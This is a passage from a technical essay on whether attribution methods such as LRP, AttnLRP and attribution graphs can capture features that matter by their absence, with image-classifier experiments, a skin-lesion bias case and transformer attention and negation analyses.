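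Negative relevance doesn't prove that the network encodes an absence. It may be noise, and it may not predict what happens when the feature is removed, since something else has to replace the feature. Hesse and colleagues therefore checked their results by adding the concept to images of the class and recomputing the ordinary map. In the green-pixel network, the average negative attribution rose from 0 to 10.4. In the skin-lesion classifier, adding a coloured patch raised it from 927 to 1,469, so the patch clearly mattered, but well over half of the negative attribution was present without it.

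### Searching for what lowers a neuron

The second remedy doesn't need an attribution method. Researchers often study a neuron by searching for the input that activates it most. If the neuron encodes the absence of a snout, this search finds inputs without snouts, which tells the researcher little. Hesse and colleagues search instead for the input that minimises the neuron's total:

x̂ = argmin_x z_j(x)

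The method uses a neuron's total input before the activation function because a ReLU would turn every negative total into 0. This works straightforwardly for ReLU neurons, but with tanh, which also has negative outputs, it may be unclear which direction stands for presence and which for absence.

Using these remedies to look for absences is new, but the algorithms themselves are not, as Hesse and colleagues acknowledge. Some attacks on image classifiers already compute the gradient for a class other than the correct one, and earlier work on visualising neurons also tried minimisation.

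#### Pasting patches into photographs

For their main ImageNet test, Hesse and colleagues took each channel in the final layer before the classifier's output and found the 100 photographs that activated it most. They pasted a 48 × 48-pixel patch into a random corner of each one and measured the activation again. The least activating patches came from sliding a window over other photographs and keeping those with the lowest values for that channel. The table gives the mean activation over all channels:

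| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In VGG19, a random patch lowered the mean by 0.30 and a least activating patch lowered it by 2.04. With 64 × 64-pixel patches, the mean fell to −0.38 for least activating patches, compared with 2.41 for random ones. The effect also appeared in earlier layers of ResNet-50, but was weaker in the middle of the network.

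Some fall in activation was expected, because the researchers had chosen the patches for their low activation and then averaged over the whole image, including the patch. The test still shows that the effect survives when the patch is moved to a different photograph, and that pasting something in isn't enough to cause it. The transformer result is harder to interpret. The part of that network that summarises the image hardly responded to the patches, so the researchers instead recorded the lowest activation at any location, which a patch chosen for its low activation will easily reduce.

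The inhibition was widespread. The effect of the least activating patches differed statistically significantly from that of random patches in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 channels of ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 neurons of the transformer.

Hesse and colleagues also tried a 2020 method by Mu and Andreas, which describes neurons with logical formulas that can include NOT. Adding the negated concept hardly changed the activation. In VGG19 the mean activation was 2.51, against 2.53 for random patches in the same channels. In these formulas, NOT means that the neuron's active regions don't overlap with the concept, which can be true of a neuron that ignores the concept.

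#### What the channels encode

Hesse and colleagues then looked at individual ResNet-50 channels that were important for particular classes. One channel that supported "Border Collie" responded to that breed's features, and patches showing a Leonberger, a large breed, lowered its activation. They suggest that this could help when part of a Border Collie's face is hidden, because the absence of Leonberger features still supports the correct class.

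Three channels illustrate the pattern. The patches shown for each are three of the eight least activating, picked by hand. The full sets show several different concepts, so the channels are less consistent than the selected patches suggest. The examples give a plausible account of how the network separates similar breeds, but they don't measure how often it does so this way.

#### Whether predictions change

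A lower activation does not necessarily change the prediction, so Hesse and colleagues tested whether it did. For each photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, they found the most important channel and pasted that channel's eight least activating patches around the border. The prediction changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches.

Most of that difference probably comes from patches adding evidence for another class, not from absence. A Leonberger patch in a photograph of a Border Collie can lower the score for "Border Collie", but it can also raise the score for "Leonberger". A repeat of the test therefore prevented any neuron from becoming more active than in the original photograph. Predictions then changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches.

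The smaller figures are better evidence about inhibition. They suggest a real but modest effect, although using patches from only one channel may understate it.

### A skin-lesion classifier that relied on a missing patch

In one collection of skin-lesion photographs, many benign lesions appear next to coloured patches, and networks can learn to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion is benign. Hesse and colleagues made an exaggerated version in which every benign training image had an artificial patch and no malignant image did. They then trained the bias-free ResNet-50 in three ways.

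The usual correction penalises attribution on the patch when explaining the correct class. Since only benign images had patches, it stopped the network from using the patch as evidence for "benign". It did nothing to stop the network from using the lack of a patch as evidence for "malignant". The new version also penalises the malignant map of the same benign image:

loss = classification loss + λ · (m_benign + m_malignant)

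Here m is the average size of the attribution inside the patch for that output, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The usual correction counts m_benign twice so that the two penalties have comparable weight.

The table gives the average accuracy over the two classes, in five runs of each method:

| Training | Same bias as in training | No patches | Bias inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
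| Presence only | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Presence and absence | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

With the bias inverted, the patches are on the malignant images instead of the benign ones. The uncorrected network misclassified almost every image. After the usual correction, it did fairly well on images without patches, so someone who tested it only on those might have thought the problem was solved. But it recognised just 17% of malignant lesions with a patch.

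Penalising both maps raised the share of malignant lesions recognised with a patch to 43%. The same network recognised 88% without a patch, so adding one still had a large effect. Hesse and colleagues' conclusion that they removed the bias therefore seems too strong, although the network's average accuracy without patches, 0.81, equals that of a network trained on unbiased images.

The advantage also varied between set-ups. When only half of the training images had the bias, the inverted test gave 0.46 with the usual correction alone and 0.64 with both corrections together. With a vision transformer, the figures were 0.56 and 0.60.

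#### The same problem in training with LRP

Bassi and colleagues had encountered a closely related problem with LRP itself. Their networks, called ISNets, learn to ignore image backgrounds through a penalty on background relevance. They point out that the map for the winning class can miss a background feature that lowers the *other* classes' scores, even though that effect can decide the prediction. The original ISNet therefore penalised background relevance in the LRP-epsilon maps for every class on every training image.

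Its training time grows with the number of classes, so Bassi and colleagues tried starting LRP from all the class scores at once. This brought back cancellation, now between classes, which can leave the penalty with nothing to act on. One of their solutions adds a combined z-plus map, where the relevances can't cancel. Another explains a single quantity that depends on all the scores:

η = ln(P / (1 − P))

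P is the softmax probability of the class with the lowest score. With two classes, η is just the difference between their scores.

Training experiments also give some evidence about which LRP rule to use. *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, which describes the original ISNet, reports that LRP-epsilon made the network resistant to background bias, while the gamma and alpha-beta rules did not in preliminary experiments.

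### Pertinent negatives

A pertinent negative is something absent from a particular input that would change its classification if added. For one handwritten 3, Dhurandhar and colleagues found that a short horizontal line at the top would have turned it into a 5. The LRP map of the same digit marked parts of the 3 and left the background neutral.

That comparison doesn't establish a general limit of LRP. The pixel values ran from −0.5 to 0.5, so blank paper wasn't coded as 0. With blank pixels coded as −1, Bach and colleagues had found strong relevance for the empty top of the digit 4.

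Adding the pertinent negatives changed the prediction every time on all three datasets that Dhurandhar and colleagues used. This confirms that the search worked, but it doesn't show that the network encodes their absence in the original class's score. Suppose an image's score is 4 for "3" and 3 for "5", and adding a line raises the score for "5" to 6 without affecting the score for "3". The prediction changes to "5", so the line is a pertinent negative, even though the score for "3" doesn't depend on its absence.

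It is hard to say what counts as adding something to a colour photograph. If adding means raising pixel values, it can erase an object. Luss, Chen and colleagues (2019) describe this problem in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, where a dark object disappears when its pixels are raised to the level of the light background behind it.

They define addition through concepts instead. Each concept, such as glasses or a moustache, has a function g_k that increases as the concept becomes more visible. The search penalises any decrease in these functions:

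Σ_k max(g_k(x) − g_k(x′), 0)

Here x is the original image and x′ is the changed image, generated by a model trained to produce realistic images. Further terms keep the number of added concepts small and push the prediction into another class. The method worked on faces, skin lesions and clothing. But it can only report the absence of concepts on its list, so reporting a missing spaniel's snout would require a separate function for that concept.

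### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image shows how a picture would have to change to get a different prediction. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) make one by taking a photograph that the network classifies as a Crested Auklet and replacing regions of it with regions from a photograph of a Red Faced Cormorant. They make these replacements in the network's internal representation, each time choosing the one that raises the cormorant's score most, until the prediction changes. In this example, the replaced region is the beak.

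This identifies what distinguishes the two birds, but a replacement removes one thing and adds another. Suppose A is a setter's snout and B a spaniel's, and the replacement changes (1, 0) to (0, 1):

| Setter score | Before | After | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2A | 2 | 0 | Presence of A |
| −2B | 0 | −2 | Absence of B |
| A − B | 1 | −1 | Both |

The score falls by 2 each time, so the result doesn't distinguish the three networks. When Hesse and colleagues ran the method on their green-pixel network, it correctly picked out the green pixel but didn't show whether the network relied on the pixel's presence, its absence or both. The ambiguity comes from the replacement, not from counterfactual images as such.

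Replacing regions has a practical advantage. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) points out that the second photograph can come from an existing dataset. Adding a concept on its own requires a way to generate it.

Newer generative models make this easier. In one example from *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025), a network classified two people as young. Adding glasses changed neither prediction, while turning the man's hair grey made the network classify him as old. Adding glasses is a fairly clean test of an absence, and it showed that the absence of glasses did not decide either prediction. The hair result is less clear because the edit both added grey hair and removed the original colour.

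*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) lets users switch named concepts on or off while a model generates the image. Switching on a single concept comes close to the comparison in the definition of encoded absence. But the method preserves correlations between features, so the new image may contain other changes that usually accompany the concept. If the score falls, one of those changes could be the cause.

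## Relevance in transformers

Text should be a good place to study absences because anyone can add a missing word to a sentence, whereas adding a missing concept to a photograph takes a generative model. But most language models are transformers, which contain operations that LRP's basic rules don't cover.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. In an attention layer, every token produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The match between token j's query and token i's key gives an attention score, and a softmax turns all of token j's scores into weights A_ji that add up to 1. The output for token j is the weighted sum of the values, where p runs over the entries of the value vector:

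O_jp = Σ_i A_ji V_ip

Each block of the network also contains layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a token's vector and divides by the standard deviation.

The basic rule multiplies an activation by a fixed weight. In A_ji V_ip, both factors are activations, so the rule doesn't determine how to divide relevance between them. Multiplying each factor by its gradient assigns too much relevance. For the product 2 × 3 = 6, each factor receives 6, for a total of 12, which is twice the relevance available.

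### Two ways to handle attention

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, give each factor of a product half of its relevance. For the attention weights, this leads to

R(A_ji) = Σ_p A_ji V_ip · R(O_jp) / (2 O_jp + ε)

The values receive the same terms, summed over j instead of p. The same rule divides the relevance of an attention score between the query and the key.

For a softmax with inputs x_i and outputs s_i, the rule is

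R(x_i) = x_i · (R(s_i) − s_i Σ_k R(s_k))

This softmax rule is Input×Gradient applied to one layer, and it doesn't conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend the loss by pointing out that a softmax whose N inputs are all zero still outputs 1/N for each, so it behaves as if it had a bias that absorbs the missing relevance.

LRP passes relevance through layer normalisation unchanged. Input×Gradient would fail at this step because doubling a token's vector hardly changes the normalised result, and a hidden bias would absorb over 99% of the relevance.

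The main alternative is CP-LRP (conservative propagation), which Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022. It treats the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance of an attention layer's output goes to the values and none to the queries or keys. A similar, older rule applies to recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and contain gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply a signal. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) assigns all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, since the gate has already determined how much of the signal passes.

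AttnLRP's rules remain in use. For example, *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) adopts them for models that handle both images and text.

### How well the maps predict removal

Achtibat and colleagues tested the maps by replacing parts of the input with a neutral value, once starting with the most relevant parts and once with the least relevant. A larger area between the two resulting curves indicated a better map. For question answering, they counted how often the most relevant token was in the correct answer.

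| Model and task | Measure | AttnLRP | CP-LRP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16, ImageNet photographs | Area | 6.19 | 2.53 | 4.71 |
| LLaMa 2-7b, film reviews | Area | 2.50 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| LLaMa 2-7b, next word in Wikipedia | Area | 10.93 | 7.85 | 9.79 |
| Mixtral 8x7b, questions | Top token | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Flan-T5-XL, questions | Top token | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The first row overstates the benefit of AttnLRP's treatment of attention, because AttnLRP used the gamma rule in the linear layers of the vision transformer while CP-LRP used epsilon. With gamma, CP-LRP reached 6.06, so nearly all of the gap came from the linear layers. The large gap on Mixtral is more informative. Mixtral has additional softmax and multiplication steps outside attention, while Flan-T5-XL, on which the two methods score almost the same, has only standard attention.

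Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, found that the ranking of methods depends on the model. They used 29,000 sentences in which a model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb, and applied each method to the difference between the two verbs' logits. The subject of the sentence should receive the highest relevance, so a method scored 1 if it ranked the subject first, 1/2 if second, and so on, averaged over the sentences. On Llama-3.2-1B, AttnLRP scored 0.81 and LRP with constant attention weights scored 0.53. On GPT-2 small, AttnLRP scored 0.63, LRP with constant attention weights 0.71, and ALTI-Logit, a related method that doesn't pass relevance back through the feed-forward layers, 0.81. They can't yet explain the difference between model families.

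Arras and colleagues also checked the signs, counting a token as correct if it was in the subject and had positive relevance, or was outside the subject and had zero or negative relevance. Random numbers score 0.5 on this test, while the two LRP variants scored between 0.23 and 0.45 on all six models. They conclude that the test's assumption is wrong, since relevance need not change sign at the edge of the subject. That seems fair, but it also means positive relevance on a word is weak evidence that the word bears on the grammatical choice.

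### One function, several explanations

Two networks that compute the same function should get the same explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues call this requirement implementation invariance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that AttnLRP's product rule violates it.

Their proof uses the function x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. One network computes x₁x₂ and then multiplies by x₃, while the other computes x₂x₃ first.

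| Order of multiplication | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| All three at once | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Halving the relevance at each step gives the most to whichever factor enters last. The third row follows from AttnLRP's general rule, which gives each of N factors an equal share, but it isn't part of the proof. Setting any one input to zero removes the entire output of 24, regardless of the order.

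You et al. then trained two small softmax-free attention networks on handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights and computed the same function, but multiplied their matrices in a different order. Their AttnLRP maps had a correlation of 0.79. A standard transformer has a softmax between the two matrix products, which prevents this particular regrouping. The result shows that the rule is sensitive to the order of multiplication, but it doesn't show how much this matters in a normal language model.

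The second experiment compared LRP with leave-one-out, which hides one token at a time and records the change in the logit. It used BERT, an older transformer, on two collections of film reviews, SST (single sentences) and IMDB (whole reviews). The last two columns give the area between the removal curves.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Area, SST | Area, IMDB |
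|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

Bypassing the softmax more than doubled the agreement on SST but made almost no difference on IMDB. When it was bypassed in one layer at a time, the gains on SST were largest around layers 6 and 10 of 12.

You et al. attribute much of the error to the softmax rule. If all the scores are large and similar, the attention weights are nearly uniform and the gradient gives little information, even though removing one token could change the result a lot. This explanation is plausible, but CP-LRP also drops the half share of relevance that AttnLRP gives to the attention weights, so comparing the two methods doesn't isolate the effect of the softmax rule.

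The bottom row of the table is a reason not to treat leave-one-out as the ground truth. When the researchers removed many tokens in turn from IMDB reviews, the leave-one-out ranking did much worse than either LRP variant. A long review often makes the same point several times, so hiding one of two redundant words changes little.

### Rules for basic operations

New architectures usually need new LRP code. DynamicLRP, released in December 2025, avoids this by defining rules for basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) gives rules for 47 basic operations. The rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations (99.92%) in 15 architectures, including speech recognisers and Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer.

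DynamicLRP works backwards through the record of operations that deep-learning software keeps for computing gradients. This record omits some of the numbers that LRP needs. For example, the software doesn't store the terms of a sum, because the sum's gradient doesn't depend on them. When this happens, DynamicLRP postpones dividing the relevance, continues back through the record until it can reconstruct the missing values, and then completes the postponed step, which is called a promise.

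On a question-answering test, the most relevant token lay inside the model's own answer 97.5% of the time for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large. It lay inside the correct answer 93.7% and 95.1% of the time, respectively. On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP tied at 1.46 on the area between removal curves. DynamicLRP processed more images per second but needed more memory. For that test, Lee and Millan Arias skipped the softmax and sent relevance only through the last matrix product of each attention layer, so the tie is stronger evidence for their software than for a softmax rule.

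Full coverage means that every operation has a rule, not that the rule is a good one. For a sum c = a + b, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance by absolute size:

R_a = R_c · |a| / (|a| + |b|)

With a = 3, b = −1 and a relevance of 2, this rule gives a 1.5 and b 0.5, where LRP-0 would give them 3 and −1. Bach and colleagues used the same kind of division as their counterexample. Transformers add each layer's output to its input, so the rule would apply throughout the network, and a layer that lowered the score could get positive relevance for doing so. Working with basic operations also makes the map depend on the order in which a program multiplies its factors, the problem that You and colleagues identified.

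### Tokens that compete for attention

A token can affect the output just by drawing attention away from other tokens, because attention weights add up to 1. Suppose an attention head attends to "superb", with a value of 4, and a filler word, with a value of 0. Both have an attention score of 0, so each gets a weight of 1/2 and the output is 2. Then add a distractor with a score of ln 2 and a value of 0. It gets a weight of 1/2, the other two words get 1/4 each, and the output falls to 1.

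In the shorter text, the output is 2 partly because the distractor is absent. LRP can't assign relevance to that absence because a missing token has no query, key or value, and no position in the map. One can recode a blank pixel from 0 to −1, but a missing token has no input value to recode.

In the longer text, the distractor has a position, but CP-LRP still gives it a relevance of 0 because its value contributes nothing to the sum. AttnLRP passes half of the output's relevance to the attention weights, and its softmax rule gives the distractor's attention score a relevance of 0.69 × (0 − 0.5 × 0.5) = −0.17. In this example, only AttnLRP's result reflects that the word lowered the output.

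The sign isn't dependable, though, because the relevance depends on where zero lies, as it does with recoded pixels. Subtracting ln 2 from all three scores leaves the attention weights unchanged, but the distractor's score then gets a relevance of 0, the score of "superb" gets −0.26 and the filler's gets 0.09.

These figures are derived from the rules, not measured on a trained model. There seems to be no published test of whether AttnLRP finds such distractors in practice. CP-LRP agrees better with leave-one-out on SST, which suggests that the softmax rule can add more error than information, at least in BERT.

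### One number for a whole embedding

The model receives each token as hundreds of numbers, each with its own relevance. A heatmap of a sentence shows one number per token, usually the sum of these relevances, so positive and negative relevances can cancel, as they can across the colour channels of a pixel.

Showing the separate values solves the problem for a pixel, but it is less useful for embeddings, whose individual entries often have no meaning of their own. For example, if an embedding of (1, 1) feeds a linear score with weights of (1, −1), LRP-0 gives the two entries relevances of 1 and −1. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the embedding becomes (√2, 0) and the weights become (0, −√2). The score is still 0, but both relevances are now 0 too. The positive and negative totals therefore depend on the choice of axes, even though their sum does not.

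Reporting two totals per token therefore doesn't reliably show whether a zero hides large effects.

### Negated words and omitted words

A text can state that something is absent or leave it unmentioned. LRP can assign relevance to the tokens of "no fever" in a medical note, but a note that never mentions fever has no fever-related tokens to which LRP could assign it.

The 2017 study by Arras and colleagues is one of the few to examine negation with LRP. It used a recurrent network that other researchers had trained to rate film reviews on a five-point scale, and explained the class "very negative". The words "not" and "n't" received negative relevance before a negative word such as "horrible" or "waste", and positive relevance before a positive word such as "funny" or "good", which fits the meaning of the phrases. These examples show that LRP can reflect negation, but not how often it does,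 because they come from individual heatmaps and the network chose the correct class only 46.3% of the time.

A map with one number per word still can't show that two words work together. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, 2024) applied LRP to BERT's positive rating of "That was not bad" and found high relevance for both "not" and "bad". The paper's own method assigns relevance to sets of words. If the score were 0.1 with only "not", −0.1 with only "bad" and 1 with both, the single words would get 0.1 and −0.1, and the pair would get the remaining 1. In the actual sentence, too, the combination mattered much more than either word alone.

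The same method defines a relevance for absence, which Schnake and colleagues believe is new. In its simplest form, the relevance of "bad" being absent is the model's score with "bad" deleted, which is 0.1 in this example. This only works for words in the input, so it can't find a word that the writer left out.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) helps to explain why LRP can respond to a stated absence. It distinguishes two possible mechanisms for processing "not Y", suppressing the representation of Y and constructing a representation of "not Y". The study used LogitLens, which translates a model's intermediate states into the words they favour. After "not gas", attention layers in the middle of the model promoted "solid", and after "not in Asia" they promoted "America". In over 80% of the examples, at least one layer promoted a word related to "not Y".

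This is good evidence for construction. LRP can pass relevance down through a constructed representation because it is active, but not through a suppressed one that becomes inactive. This point about relevance is an inference, because the study didn't use LRP. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) didn't use it either. It swapped activations between negated and affirmative prompts and traced most of the effect to a few attention heads, with a peak around the fourth and fifth layers.

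LRP does not seem to have been tested on omitted words. One could adapt non-target attribution by inserting the candidate word, computing the map and checking whether the word gets negative relevance. Comparing the scores with and without the word is simpler and measures the effect of the omission directly, but both methods require someone to think of the word first.

### Features that are switched off

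The zero-activation argument holds only approximately in transformers. BERT and GPT-2 use GELU neurons, which resemble ReLU neurons but dip slightly below zero when they are off. A detector with a total of −0.75 has an activation of −0.17. If its weight to the next neuron is −1, it contributes 0.17, and LRP-0 can give the inactive detector a little positive relevance. At a total of −3, the activation is only −0.004. The detector gets less relevance the more firmly it is off, so its relevance hardly measures how much the absence matters.

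The problem arises more directly in attribution graphs, which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced in 2025 to trace how a language model arrives at a particular output. The method replaces the feed-forward layers with a transcoder, a trained substitute made up of millions of features, of which only a few are active at a time. A feature's effect on another is proportional to its own activation, so an inactive feature has no effect and by default doesn't appear in the graph. *Circuit-tracer*, an open-source version, also computes effects only for active features, input tokens and the transcoder's errors.

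The graphs' developers acknowledge this limitation and give an example where it matters. Claude has "can't answer" features, which are suppressed by features for familiar names. When the model makes up a fact about somebody, part of the explanation may be that the "can't answer" features were off, but a graph of active features doesn't show why they were off.

A user who already suspects a particular inactive feature can add it to the graph, but finding such a feature among tens of millions is harder. For the example above, the developers compared prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, Michael Batkin, and examined the features that were active in at least one of the two. The reasoning is the same as in non-target attribution. The developers have also suggested looking for inactive features that would switch on if a single other feature were removed.

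The first graphs took the attention weights as given, much as CP-LRP does. The version in a later post on the Transformer Circuits Thread also attributes the attention scores to pairs of features. This could help show why one token received more attention than others, but it doesn't by itself show inactive features.

Researchers have since built similar graphs with LRP. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses them to study the mistakes of language models. It removes hidden states whose relevance falls below a fixed threshold, which keeps the graphs readable. This probably also removes some states that matter, because large positive and negative relevances can cancel and leave a state below the threshold.
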